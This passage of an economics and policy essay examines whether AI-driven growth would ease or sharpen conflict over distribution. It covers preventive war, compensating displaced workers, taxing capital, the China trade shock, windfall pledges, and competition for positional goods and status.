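Full belief in AI's power brings a different danger, which is preventive war. If AI can multiply wealth a thousandfold, it can presumably multiply military power too, and a state that expects its rival to get there first has a reason to attack while it still can. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine what would push a state towards such an attack. According to the newsletter Import AI, a later version of their study finds that war becomes more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI. Drexler therefore needs leaders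 to believe both that AI will make everyone rich and that nobody can safely use it to conquer anyone. Leaders who believe only in AI's power may be more dangerous than leaders who accept neither claim.

### Attack, defence and the scramble before plenty

In the worked example, a party that accepts half is certain to receive it. Real parties have to worry that the other side will grab first. A much larger total can remove almost all the temptation to grab out of greed and still leave that fear as strong as ever. Suppose a party thinks that if it waits, there is a 20% chance that its rival will take all the growth and leave it with 0.5. With logarithmic values and a thousandfold expansion, it would strike first even if its attempt had up to a 26% chance of failing, compared with 8% if it trusted its rival. On the steepest curve, the threshold rises from 0.04% to 20%.

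Drexler's own numbers show the same problem. In *Coercive Cooperation* (Drexler, 2025), two great powers each choose between cooperating and seeking domination. If both cooperate, each gets 95. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both do, either could win or lose. Drexler thinks that informed, rational states with confidence in each other would cooperate. Without that confidence, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by seeking domination whatever the other does, because 100 is more than 95 and an uncertain contest is better than certain defeat. Drexler admits that a gap of only five points may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary, reclaiming sacred national soil".

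Good defences would make an attempt at domination worth less than the 95 from cooperating if they raised its chance of ending at −100 above 2.5%. Drexler draws here on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that states have least to fear from one another when defence is easier than attack and when they can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (Drexler, 2024), he suggests that AI could create these conditions. Defensive weapons need not be better than offensive ones if automated factories can build vastly more of them and inspections can confirm that neither side is building anything else.

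In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon, another political scientist, doubts that AI will produce a perfect defence against nuclear attack. He also doubts that it will let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike. Nobody could test such a strike in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons around or deliver them in other ways. This may be enough for Drexler's argument, since even a one-in-ten risk of nuclear retaliation makes a grab a bad bet on the logarithmic curve. But the threat of retaliation protects only those who have nuclear weapons or an ally who would use them on their behalf.

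The safety of the arrangement also depends on what leaders believe. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that a state might attack because it fears a disarming strike, even if one is technically impossible. The contributors disagree about whether speed would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows what their rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks the danger is racing itself, because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety.

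In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), Drexler argues that no state can be confident of winning, and that this uncertainty gives all of them a reason to look for something safer. He accepts that the situation could become unstable if one side seemed to be winning, since the other might then take extreme measures, possibly including nuclear ones.

The same essay lists the order in which he expects AI to deliver the important capabilities. Provably secure software comes first, followed by ways to verify what a rival is doing without exposing its secrets. Huge productive capacity comes next, and mass deployment of verified defences comes last because it depends on all the others. If he is right, states will for a time be able to produce weapons on an enormous scale but not defend against them. Whoever is ahead during that period might be able to lock in how everything that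 follows is divided. The competition to get ahead could therefore be fiercest just before plenty arrives, when there is most to win and no agreed division to protect.

Drexler's answer is a "late pivot", in which states keep competing for now while analysts on each side prepare plans for switching to defence once the risks become obvious. He thinks much of what they build for the arms race could later serve defensive purposes. That is possible, but a state in the lead has the least reason to switch, and a state that is behind may not trust the leader to do so. Frelinger and Mueller make a less ambitious proposal in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), one that doesn't depend on anyone believing in a thousandfold expansion. They want the United States to put avoiding disaster on the way to advanced AI ahead of winning the race, partly by making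 its AI industry harder to cripple.

### Giving a little to everyone

Drexler's argument gives reasons to share with parties that can resist, while Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, offer reasons to share with people who can't. They ask how the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, should change whatever view of distribution someone already holds, and they don't defend a particular theory of justice.

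If superintelligence might kill everyone, then a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI bears part of that risk, though nobody asked her. Bostrom and colleagues argue that fairness therefore entitles her, and everyone else alive at the time, to a share of the benefits if things go well.

Another reason is insurance. Nobody knows for certain who will build superintelligence or where, so most parties could gain by agreeing in advance to share the proceeds. Suppose two parties each have an even chance of ending up with 900 or 100. If they value resources logarithmically, that gamble is worth only as much to each as a guaranteed 300, so both should prefer a guaranteed 500. Bostrom and colleagues apply the same reasoning to power. Most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a one-in-ten chance of controlling ten lives and otherwise control none.

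This gives the parties a reason to choose the equal split over the 90/10 one, which growth alone did not. But once a party is more than 73% sure that it will get the 900, it does better to refuse the guaranteed 500 and take its chances. So the parties have to agree while the outcome is still in doubt, and the agreement has to bind the winner afterwards.

The remaining reason is that generosity would take a smaller share of the giver's wealth. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of it would be enough to pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. That growth would take about six doublings, or roughly two centuries at the pace of the past hundred years, but sixteen years at 30% annual growth. A single state might become so rich that 0.1% of its GDP could give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life. Whether that state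 gave anything at all would then matter much more than whether it gave 0.1% or 10%.

Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. They would extend it beyond incomes to any value that a limited amount of resources can satisfy and that people oppose only because of its cost. Their example is a planner who cares mostly about letting people eat meat and only slightly about animal welfare. In a poor country, the planner allows factory farming because it is cheap. In a rich enough country, even this slight concern is enough to end it, though a planner with no concern for animals would never do so. They also think this generosity could help when people are unsure what is right, because a rich society can afford to give something to each moral view that might be correct.

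The argument applies only to values that people oppose solely because of their cost, so it leaves out many of the bitterest conflicts. A rich city could easily afford a northern temple, but the worshippers in the south never objected to the price. A guaranteed minimum income may be enough for wage earners who want a decent income. It does little for those who want half of the total, because they could receive the minimum and still get only 0.1% of the total while the shareholders keep the rest.

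An income floor also has to survive changes in who holds power. Bostrom and colleagues warn that the transition could concentrate wealth among very few people, and that automated policing and surveillance could let a regime stay in power without public support. Such a regime could afford to keep paying everyone $40,000 a year, but would have little to fear if it stopped.

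## Whether those who lose would be compensated

A country can become rich enough to make everyone better off and still leave some of its people poorer than before. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed judging a change by whether its winners *could* compensate its losers in full and still gain. A change that meets this standard is called a *potential Pareto improvement*, and it becomes an actual one only if the losers receive that compensation.

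Suppose accounting firms use AI to replace 10,000 bookkeepers, who cannot find other work. The bookkeepers lose 500 million dollars a year in pay. The firms' owners and customers gain 900 million, after paying for the AI. If they gave the bookkeepers 600 million of this, the bookkeepers would be 100 million better off than before and the winners 300 million. A change passes Kaldor's test if the winners could afford such a payment. It passes Hicks's test if the losers could not afford to pay the winners to give it up. The bookkeepers could offer at most 500 million to prevent something worth 900 million, so the AI passes both tests even if nobody compensates them. Kaldor thought that whether to pay compensation was a political question, on which economists had no special authority.

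The winners can fully compensate the losers only if they gain more than the losers lose. If the AI cost almost as much as the bookkeepers had, the winners might gain only 20 million, which wouldn't cover the bookkeepers' loss of 500 million. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, raised this possibility in June 2026 with the economists Philip Trammell and Alex Imas. Trammell thought it would take an unlikely coincidence, because AI that could replace whole professions would probably also make the economy grow very fast.

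### When labour-saving technology makes everyone better off

Whether losers can be compensated depends largely on what it costs to transfer money to them from winners. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, start with the easy case, in which transfers cost nothing and markets work well. Any technology that raises output can then make everyone better off, and everyone has reason to support it once the transfers are in place. But Korinek and Stiglitz call Luddism, the machine-breaking movement in the English textile industry two centuries ago, a rational response for workers who lose from automation and get too little in return.

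Compensating the losers in full may not win their support, because people reject offers they find insulting. They do so even in the ultimatum game, a laboratory experiment in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. Korinek and Stiglitz infer that workers who could block a technology would demand part of the gain. The bookkeepers might therefore turn down 501 million, even though it would leave them slightly richer than before.

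Bostrom and colleagues argue for agreeing in advance to share the gains, which is a form of insurance. In principle, a market could sell this insurance, and innovators would then owe workers a payout when the machines arrived. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that governments that tax the winners do roughly what a complete market would have done, so defenders of free markets have less reason to object than they think.

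Nobody sells such insurance, partly because an insurer can't easily write a contract about a machine that nobody has invented. By the time people could describe AI well enough to insure against it, the risk was already large and the premium would have been high. The innovators, who would have to pay out, also know more about the risk than the workers do, and they would have little reason to work on an invention if they had to give up everything they earned from it.

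In practice, redistribution has a cost, because taxes change what people do. *China Syndrome*, by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, uses a typical estimate that raising a dollar in tax costs the economy another 40 cents. At that rate, the winners would have to give up 700 million to get 500 million to the bookkeepers, and would still be 200 million ahead. If the extra cost were more than 80 cents, full compensation would take more than the winners' entire gain. Korinek and Stiglitz think that compensation for AI is probably affordable, partly because governments can change more than tax rates. For example, they could shorten patents so that the new technology becomes cheap for everyone sooner.

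In some cases, too, no transfer could help. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of farming, which improved around the start of the twentieth century. Crop prices collapsed, and farmers' incomes fell with them. Many farmers could not borrow the money to move to the cities, and they stopped buying what the cities made, so urban workers suffered too. On this account, which Korinek and Stiglitz offer as one interpretation of the Great Depression, better technology left nobody with a gain to share, at least for some years.

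If governments redistribute nothing, workers have to hope that the gains will reach them eventually. The gains from the first Industrial Revolution did, though an entire generation may have lost out. Wages rose in part because the public paid for schools, which employers supported because they needed educated workers. Owners of machines that can do mental work would have less reason to pay for anyone's education.

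### How automation could cut labour's share

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, describe what would happen if AI removed the need for workers altogether. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated unless wars, spendthrift heirs or taxes interrupt the process. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, when machines still needed workers. Whenever the rich accumulated more capital, the return on it fell and wages rose. Capital owners in rich countries have therefore continued to receive between 20% and 40% of income, and workers the rest.

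Once machines can run without workers, this correction stops. If workers earn 60 and owners earn 40, and wages stay flat while capital income grows by 15% a year, then after twenty years owners earn 655 and labour's share of income has fallen from 60% to 8%. After forty years it is about 0.5%.

The workers in this example are no poorer than when they started, so by the Pareto standard nobody owes them compensation. They might still object to having almost no share of an economy that has grown more than a hundredfold. Workers could also become poorer in absolute terms. Korinek and Stiglitz expect machines that compete directly with workers to push wages down at first. In Pascual Restrepo's model, as Agrawal and colleagues report, wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do a person's work. Labour's share of income then approaches zero even if people keep some jobs, and taxes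 on wages can no longer pay for much.

Most people own too little capital to make up the difference. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. According to Trammell and Patel, it is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares, which 42% of Americans do not own. The highest figure on record for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If nearly all income came from capital, income would be divided about as unequally as capital is. Poorer households also hold much of their wealth in their homes, which add nothing to the output of robot factories.

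After that, Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep widening, because the rich save more and can buy into fast-growing private companies that are closed to small investors. Poor countries would fall behind too. They have been catching up by combining imported machinery with plentiful labour, and that would stop working once labour is no longer scarce anywhere.

### The dispute over taxing capital

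Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. They think redistribution would get easier in one respect, since nobody would have to be rewarded for working hard. But the tax would have to be global because capital would move even more easily than it does now. If a country raises its tax, an investor who earns 5% a year and puts all new investment elsewhere needs about a decade to have twice as much capital abroad as at home. At a return of 100% a year, the same shift takes no more than a year.

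The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes both the forecast and the remedy. For labour's share of income to reach zero, either machines must replace people perfectly at every task, or capital must grow faster than labour income for ever. Investors will keep adding machines only if each new one earns enough to satisfy them. Rapid progress makes this harder because it makes last year's machines obsolete. If equipment loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return on top, each new machine has to earn 33% a year, however many machines already exist. Albrecht therefore thinks capital's share might rise to 70% or 80% and stop there.

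Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying the tax. If savers insist on 4% after tax and the government takes half of all returns, they will invest only in machines that earn at least 8%. People then build fewer machines, each worker has less equipment, and wages fall. A worldwide tax does not prevent this, because savers can spend their money instead of investing it.

The two sides are partly describing different periods. Albrecht's argument applies while wages still depend on how much equipment workers have. In the fully automated economy Trammell and Patel describe, wages no longer depend on it, so the tax would not lower workers' pay, though they concede it would slow growth more than it would today. A government that adopted their tax too early could therefore hurt the people it meant to help. But if it waits, the owners of capital may by then be able to stop the tax.

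A government could also tax consumption or land instead of capital, a suggestion Albrecht attributes to Basil Halperin. Korinek and Stiglitz had already argued that all the gains from automation would eventually go to the owners of something like land, which nobody can make more of, and that a government could tax it without discouraging production. Trammell and Patel reply that natural resources account for only about 5% of income today, which limits what such a tax could raise for a long time. In January 2026 they added that a flat tax on consumption, returned to everyone in equal payments, would cause no waste in a simple model of an automated economy. The payments would give people an income, but Trammell and Patel think a few families could still end up owning nearly all the capital.

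Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, doubts that labour's share of income has to collapse. Imas described to Patel an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print and would pay much more if a person had made it than if AI had. If people will also pay to have a human doctor deliver a diagnosis, spending could shift towards such work as everything else gets cheap. Trammell replied that a Mongolian centuries ago, trying to predict what a richer society would buy, might have guessed that people would get their fill of horses, yurts and yogurt and spend the rest on singers. Instead, people invented other things to buy, and singers still earn a negligible share of income. Imas does not claim to know how this will turn out and wants better data on what people would pay for, which seems right because nobody has measured it.

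### What the United States paid after the China shock

The growth of trade with China gives some evidence of what a rich democracy does when most people gain and some lose heavily. Congress granted China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, and China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Over the next two decades, upheaval reshaped American towns that made textiles and furniture (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025, *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*).

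The earlier *China Syndrome*, by Autor and colleagues, compared 722 local labour markets across the country by their exposure to Chinese imports between 1990 and 2007. For each additional $1,000 of imports per worker, wage and salary income fell by $549 a year per working-age adult, while government transfers rose by $58 per resident. About two thirds of Americans are of working age, so $58 per resident comes to roughly $87 per working-age adult, or about 16% of the lost pay. Hanson has since said that transfers replaced around 15% of all lost income, according to GPB, Georgia's public broadcaster.

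Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme Congress created for workers who lose their jobs to imports, accounted for only 23 cents of the $58. Medical benefits contributed about $18, retirement benefits $10 and disability benefits $8, although some of these estimates are imprecise. People got help mainly if they were old, ill or poor enough to qualify for it regardless of why they had lost work.

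Cheaper goods made up for some of the loss, but not for everyone. SCCEI's *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, reports that 6.3% of Americans lost real income even after counting lower prices. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that the average resident of many local areas probably lost, even using high estimates of the benefit to consumers. Hanson told Brookings that nothing in the work by Autor and colleagues contradicts the view that free trade raises GDP. The United States could therefore probably have compensated everyone who lost from trade with China and still left the winners better off.

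People who lose out to AI might be compensated more generously than those who lost out to trade with China, who were a small and scattered minority. If AI put a large part of the workforce out of a job, the losers could outvote the winners. The speed of job losses matters too. Imas pointed out to Patel that governments spent quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, and thinks a sudden rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points would count as a national emergency. Imas worries more about gradual losses. Machines replaced America's telephone operators so slowly between 1920 and 1940 that no emergency arose, and most of the operators ended up in worse-paid work. The China shock was also slow. On this reasoning, workers are least likely to be compensated if AI replaces them one profession at a time.

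### Why promises to share later are hard to believe

AI companies could promise to share their gains once they are rich, but Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that workers would believe them, since the companies could keep saying they are not rich enough yet. A well-meaning innovator also gains little by acting alone, because one company's taxes hardly affect inequality across the economy. Each company has reason to avoid tax and lobby for exemptions while hoping that the others will pay enough to keep the public content.

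Daron Acemoglu gave a more general explanation in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003). He argued that courts can enforce private contracts, but no higher authority can enforce a contract with the rulers, so whoever holds power next year can break a bargain made this year. The theorem in the title comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who had argued that people who can bargain freely and enforce their contracts will reach an efficient outcome, whoever holds the legal rights at the start. A political version would imply that harmful policies never last, because the people they hurt could pay the rulers to change them and both would gain.

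In the invented country, suppose the AI companies need the wage earners' cooperation for another ten years. The shareholders offer them half of the companies' income from the eleventh year on if they stop resisting automation now. In that year the companies earn 500 billion dollars, so keeping the promise would cost the shareholders 250 billion a year. They would lose very little by breaking it, because machines do the work and a strike now hurts only the strikers. The wage earners foresee this, so they refuse the offer and keep resisting. Both sides would have preferred the deal if the shareholders could have bound themselves to it.

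Workers might use votes instead of strikes, since a parliament can tax the companies without their consent. But Acemoglu and James Robinson, cited by Trammell and Patel, argue that democracy itself spread because industrialisation made a large, easily organised workforce essential to production. If so, workers who are no longer essential may lose political power as well.

Trammell and Patel answer that people can have power because they could cause destruction, not only because production depends on them, and that AI may spread the means of destruction widely. They compare power to physical fitness, which people once got from work and now have to get from the gym. The comparison is hopeful, but they do not say how people would maintain their power once work no longer provides it. Bargaining power that depends on many people being able to release a virus would be a terrible foundation for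 a welfare state, and Trammell and Patel hope that nobody would have enough of it to cripple the world.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who wins

One way around the problem is to make the promise binding while it still costs little. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, another form of insurance, under which AI companies would commit in advance to give away a large part of any extraordinarily high profits. They had in mind profits that only transformative AI could produce, such as 1% of the world's output, which today is more than a trillion dollars a year. A company that thinks it has little chance of ever earning so much gives up almost nothing by signing and gains some goodwill.

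The clause would share the wealth of a transformed economy without compensating the people harmed during the transition, because the bookkeepers would lose their jobs long before any company's profits reached a trillion dollars. The leading companies also have the least reason to sign it, since they already expect to win.

Those who promise to share their gains may also change their minds afterwards. In 2019 OpenAI limited what its first outside investors could earn to 100 times their money. Anything beyond that would go to its non-profit parent. OpenAI removed the limit when it restructured in 2025, after negotiations with two state attorneys general, and the non-profit received about a quarter of the company. The new arrangement may leave the public better or worse off, but the limit lasted only until investors had reason to think it might one day reduce their returns.

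Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is often quoted as saying that growth will be easy in the age of AI and distribution hard. *Growth is really easy; it's the distribution that's hard*, a February 2026 column in The Korea Times, presents the remark as a warning about inequality, but Amodei made it in an interview with Patel while defending the policy of denying advanced chips and data centres to China. Patel had objected that both countries would be richer if they traded. Amodei replied that, if companies manage to build powerful AI, "growth and economic value will come very easily", while the distribution of wealth and political freedom will not. He was therefore arguing for giving up some growth to keep power out of the wrong hands.

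Amodei expects countries to negotiate about the new order eventually, and wants democracies to have the stronger bargaining position when they do. The Windfall Clause takes the opposite approach, since it depends on the parties agreeing while nobody knows who will be ahead. Gaining the advantage before negotiating may be justified if one of the parties is a dictatorship that would not keep its word. But the party that is ahead will then decide how much to share, and everyone else will have to rely on its good intentions.

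### Cheques, shares and what governments have enacted

The proposals of 2025 and 2026 differ in how a government would raise the money and what people would receive. In October 2025 Anthropic published a list of options for discussion that included taxes on computing and public wealth funds with stakes in AI. As with other taxes on capital, a company can avoid a computing tax by building its next data centre in another country. Trammell suggested to Patel that a government could tax something broad, such as consumption, use the money to buy shares in AI companies, and give the shares to everyone.

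Imas prefers shares to a basic income, which pays everyone the same amount, because people who live on government payments depend on whoever is in power. A negative income tax, which tops up low incomes, has the same drawback, though it would protect people as soon as it became law. Shares take years to produce a useful income, and nobody knows which companies to buy. Patel gave the example of a portfolio full of Anthropic shares in a world where some unknown robotics firm ends up with the profits. A determined government could also confiscate shares, but taking what people already own is probably harder than stopping payments.

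Alaska invests part of its oil revenue in a public fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016, when oil money was short, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. Alaska's constitution protects the money in the fund but not the payments to residents.

Private promises are proportionally larger but depend entirely on the people who make them. Fortune reported in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge does not cover the company's profits, and the co-founders will choose the recipients.

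The closest the United States has come to giving everyone shares is a tax law of July 2025, which had nothing to do with AI. It gives each American child born from 2025 to 2028 an account with $1,000 invested in the stock market. By the time the child turned eighteen, the deposit would be worth about $3,400 at a return of 7% a year, or $112,000 if explosive growth raised returns to 30%. The law provides no such deposit for the child's parents, even if they lose their jobs to AI.

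## Goods that growth cannot multiply

A government that taxed AI heavily could pay every displaced bookkeeper a good income but could not give each of them a house on the same beach. Some goods stay as scarce in a rich country as in a poor one, so neither growth nor redistribution will end a conflict over them by increasing the supply.

John Maynard Keynes raised the problem in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that living standards in the advanced countries would rise four- to eightfold within a hundred years, and that people would by then have largely escaped the struggle for subsistence. He distinguished *absolute needs*, such as the need for food, which people have however well their neighbours are doing, from *relative needs*, which people have only because meeting those needs makes them feel superior to their neighbours. Keynes thought growth could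 satisfy the absolute needs, perhaps sooner than anyone expected, but that relative needs "may indeed be insatiable" because they rise with the general standard of living.

He still expected a happy outcome. Once saving and investing mattered less, people would come to see the love of money for its own sake as something close to a mental illness. A few would go on chasing wealth, but everyone else would stop admiring them for it. His forecast, like Marx's, therefore relies on a change in morals as well as growth.

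### Positional goods and fixed goods

A *positional good* is one whose worth depends on having more of it than others or ranking above them. First place in a race is purely positional. A law degree is partly positional. Its holder can use the knowledge whatever degrees other people have, but the degree gets its holder a job only if rival applicants have weaker qualifications.

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in his book *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) and used it more widely, without ever defining it clearly. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs what he meant: scarce goods whose supply, at least for some years, can grow little or not at all without a loss of quality. A beach counts in this wider sense, even though a swimmer would enjoy it just as much if everyone else had a beach too. Tyssedal suggests calling these "fixed supply goods",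 or *fixed goods* for short.

Conflicts over fixed goods concern rank and status, power over other people, unique places and objects, or things people hold sacred. Growth affects each differently.

### Hirsch's argument

Hirsch wanted to know why rich societies went on quarrelling about distribution when growth was supposed to make everyone better off. His answer runs roughly as follows:

1. Growth supplies most people with food, clothing and shelter.
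2. They then want things that used to be beyond their reach, such as a house in a quiet suburb, land for leisure or a leading job.
3. The supply of these things is fixed or nearly so.
4. So more and more people compete for the same number of places, and many are disappointed.

The competition can take several forms. If anyone can use the good, it becomes crowded. Families move to a suburb to be near open country, and then another suburb goes up between them and the fields. If owners can exclude people, the good goes to the highest bidders. For top jobs, employers raise the qualifications they ask for. Applicants then study longer than their parents did to get the same jobs, but the extra study doesn't increase the number of those jobs.

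Much of the effort people put into competing for fixed goods is wasted, and the competition also revives conflict over distribution. While everyone was gaining, people had less reason to care who gained most. But when they compete for fixed goods, one family's rise in income can price another out, so relative income matters again. Hirsch feared that "Hobbesian strife", a struggle of all against all, would replace the harmony of interests that Adam Smith had seen in markets.

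Critics have accused Hirsch of exaggerating. Gershuny (1978), in *Standing on each other's shoulders?*, argued that growth does more than drive up the prices of scarce goods. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, accepts that not everyone can have a holiday home in the Hamptons or a child at Harvard, but finds Hirsch's conclusions needlessly pessimistic. How much pessimism is justified depends on which goods in fixed supply people want and why.

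### Unique places and objects

Suppose a thousand families each want one of the ten houses on a bay. If all incomes rise tenfold, every family can bid ten times as much, so the same ten families get the houses and the conflict is unchanged. But if 900 of the families were previously too poor to bid, growth intensifies the conflict by bringing them into the auction.

Growth can also ease the conflict by supplying substitutes. A faster train might bring an empty bay within an hour of the city. As Tyssedal points out, a fixed supply matters little in practice when people can easily get something else that is just as good. Families who want sand and clean water can therefore all have them eventually. But a substitute won't satisfy a family that wants the house where a grandmother was born, or one that wants the original bay because it is exclusive.

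Where a good in fixed supply has no substitute, a government can still share it out. Donald Hirsch, Fred Hirsch's son, discusses this idea in the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*, a set of recollections of his father. A city could give each resident an equal allowance of scarce road space, and an international agreement could give each country carbon emission rights in proportion to its population. If people may sell their allowances, the poor will probably sell theirs to the rich, because the poor need other things more. The rich would then still do most of the driving, even though everyone started with the same allowance. Donald Hirsch says he doesn't know whether that matters.

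Two heirs who both want a single object, such as a painting, can draw lots, keep it in alternate years, or agree that one takes it and pays the other. Growth helps a little, since a richer heir can afford a larger payment. It would help more if the heir who gives up the painting mainly wanted it for its monetary value.

### Rank and status

Growth cannot raise anyone's rank without lowering someone else's, but it might change how hard people compete for rank. Hirsch expected them to compete harder, because extra food and clothing become less valuable as people get richer, but being ahead of others keeps its value.

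In *Are there social limits to growth?*, a discussion paper for Statistics Norway, economists reply that the price of status changes too. When everyone is richer, it takes more money to stand out, and this can outweigh the effect Hirsch described. A simple model illustrates the point. Each person divides an income between ordinary consumption, c, and spending for show, s. Status depends on the ratio of a person's own spending for show to everyone else's. If people are alike, they all end up spending the same amount, at the point where

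s × u′(c) = k

Here u′(c) is the value of one more unit of ordinary consumption, and k measures how much people want to stand out. On a logarithmic curve, u′(c) is 1/c, so s is always the same multiple of c. People who spend 20% of their income on standing out will still spend 20% when they are a thousand times richer. On the steeper curve, u = −1/c, the share rises from 20% to 57% after a tenfold rise in income and to more than 94% after a thousandfold rise. Because everyone spends the same amount, nobody's rank changes.

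This is a problem for the optimists, because the steeper curve was the one on which a party had almost no reason to grab a larger share of a thousandfold expansion. If that curve describes people correctly, they would be reluctant to fight over AI wealth, but they would also spend nearly all of it on outdoing one another. Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, calls such spending an arms race. However, a country could waste most of its wealth this way, on grand weddings for example, without being at war.

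### What people choose in surveys

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway tested how much people care about rank by asking them to choose between imaginary worlds. Harvard Magazine's *Mansion on the Wrong Side of Town* describes their original survey of 257 staff, faculty and students at Harvard's School of Public Health. Respondents chose between a world where they earn $50,000 a year and others earn $25,000, and one where they earn $100,000 and others earn $200,000, with the same prices in both. The first world was the choice of 48% of respondents, who gave up half of their possible income to earn more than others.

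The answers varied considerably between goods. For holidays, 85% chose more weeks for themselves even if others got still more. The economist Robin Hanson, who collected several such studies in *Mea Culpa* on Overcoming Bias, reports that respondents cared most about rank in physical attractiveness and intelligence, and cared more about rank when choosing for their child than for themselves. In a later survey by Solnick and Hemenway, published in 2005, health and safety were among the goods where rank mattered least.

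That survey seems to have asked about income twice, according to figures a reader quoted on Overcoming Bias. With the original sums, 33% preferred to be ahead. When the choice was between earning $200,000 while others earned $100,000 and earning $400,000 while others earned $800,000, 48% did. This fits the idea that people care more about rank once they have enough to live on, which would mean that growth intensifies competition for rank. But Solnick and Hemenway found no significant difference between high-income and low-income respondents.

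*Revisiting Positional Choice* (Behringer, Endres and van Treeck, 2024) reports a survey that put similar questions to 1,552 people in Germany and let them answer that they had no preference. About 33% chose the world in which they had less income but more than others, while 25% made the equivalent choice for leisure and 16% for debt. A child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose the relative advantage than the absolute one. Respondents who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose the relative advantage for nearly every item, so the answers probably reflect a concern with standing.

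Surveys may still exaggerate how much people care about relative position. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers depend on the survey's design and on what respondents know, and that people's actual choices show them pursuing real income. Migration seems to support this, since a doctor who moves from a poor country to a rich one often accepts lower social standing for higher pay. Some people also misunderstand the question. One reader of Overcoming Bias thought that $50,000 would buy more in a world where others earned $25,000, though the question holds prices fixed. And few goods are valued purely for rank or purely for their absolute level. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman found in *How Much do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (2005) that rank matters somewhat even for holidays, and that the absolute level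 matters even for cars and houses.

The surveys also can't distinguish people who want to be ahead from people who hate to be behind, because incomes are unequal in both worlds. Hemenway told Harvard Magazine about a children's party where his five-year-old son received three presents and another boy received five. His son said he would have preferred one each. The distinction matters for conflict because everyone can avoid being behind if incomes are equal, but only some people can be ahead.

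### Many ladders

People who lose on one measure of rank can often choose another. If a town of a thousand people has a hundred clubs, each with its own ranking, a hundred people can be at the top instead of one. A reader of Overcoming Bias described a simpler version of this, which is to stop seeing people who cost too much to keep up with. That is cheaper than buying a bigger house. Growth should make such escapes easier, since people with more free time can take up more pursuits. But the best bowls player in town may still envy the mayor, because people value some kinds of rank more than others.

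Losing rank would also do less harm if, as Drexler suggests in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the poor could live very well while the rich stayed ahead of them. In a poor society, people at the bottom may lose their homes or their children's health, so they have good reason to fight for a higher place. If everyone had a comfortable income, people who fell to the bottom would lose only their rank. This is probably the most that growth can do for conflicts over status, because it can't create more places at the top.

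### Whether growth makes people happier

If people cared only about their relative position, a general rise in income would leave them no happier. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin published evidence of something like this. *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) defines the paradox as the finding that richer countries are happier on average than poorer ones at any given time, yet long-run growth in GDP per person has no meaningful correlation with long-run growth in happiness. Two possible explanations are that people compare themselves with others and that they get used to what they have.

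The Happier Lives Institute's *Will faster economic growth make us happier?* identifies the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers as the source of the main challenge to the Easterlin paradox. They argued in 2008 that the paradox is an illusion and that growth makes people happier. Easterlin answered that such critics had confused short-term changes with long-term trends. Happiness falls in a slump and recovers in a boom, so data from a short period can show happiness and income rising together even if booms and slumps have no lasting effect on happiness.

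Later work has not settled the matter. A study described by the Economics Observatory found no significant correlation between income growth and happiness growth in high-income countries from 2009 to 2019. Ten years is a short period by Easterlin's standards, but this one began in a slump and ended in an expansion, which on his account should have made a link easier to find. Founders Pledge's *Does Economic Growth Meaningfully Improve Well-being?* accepts Easterlin's small estimates, but finds that even these would add up to a very large gain if growth were one percentage point faster for forty years in a country with as many people as Ethiopia.

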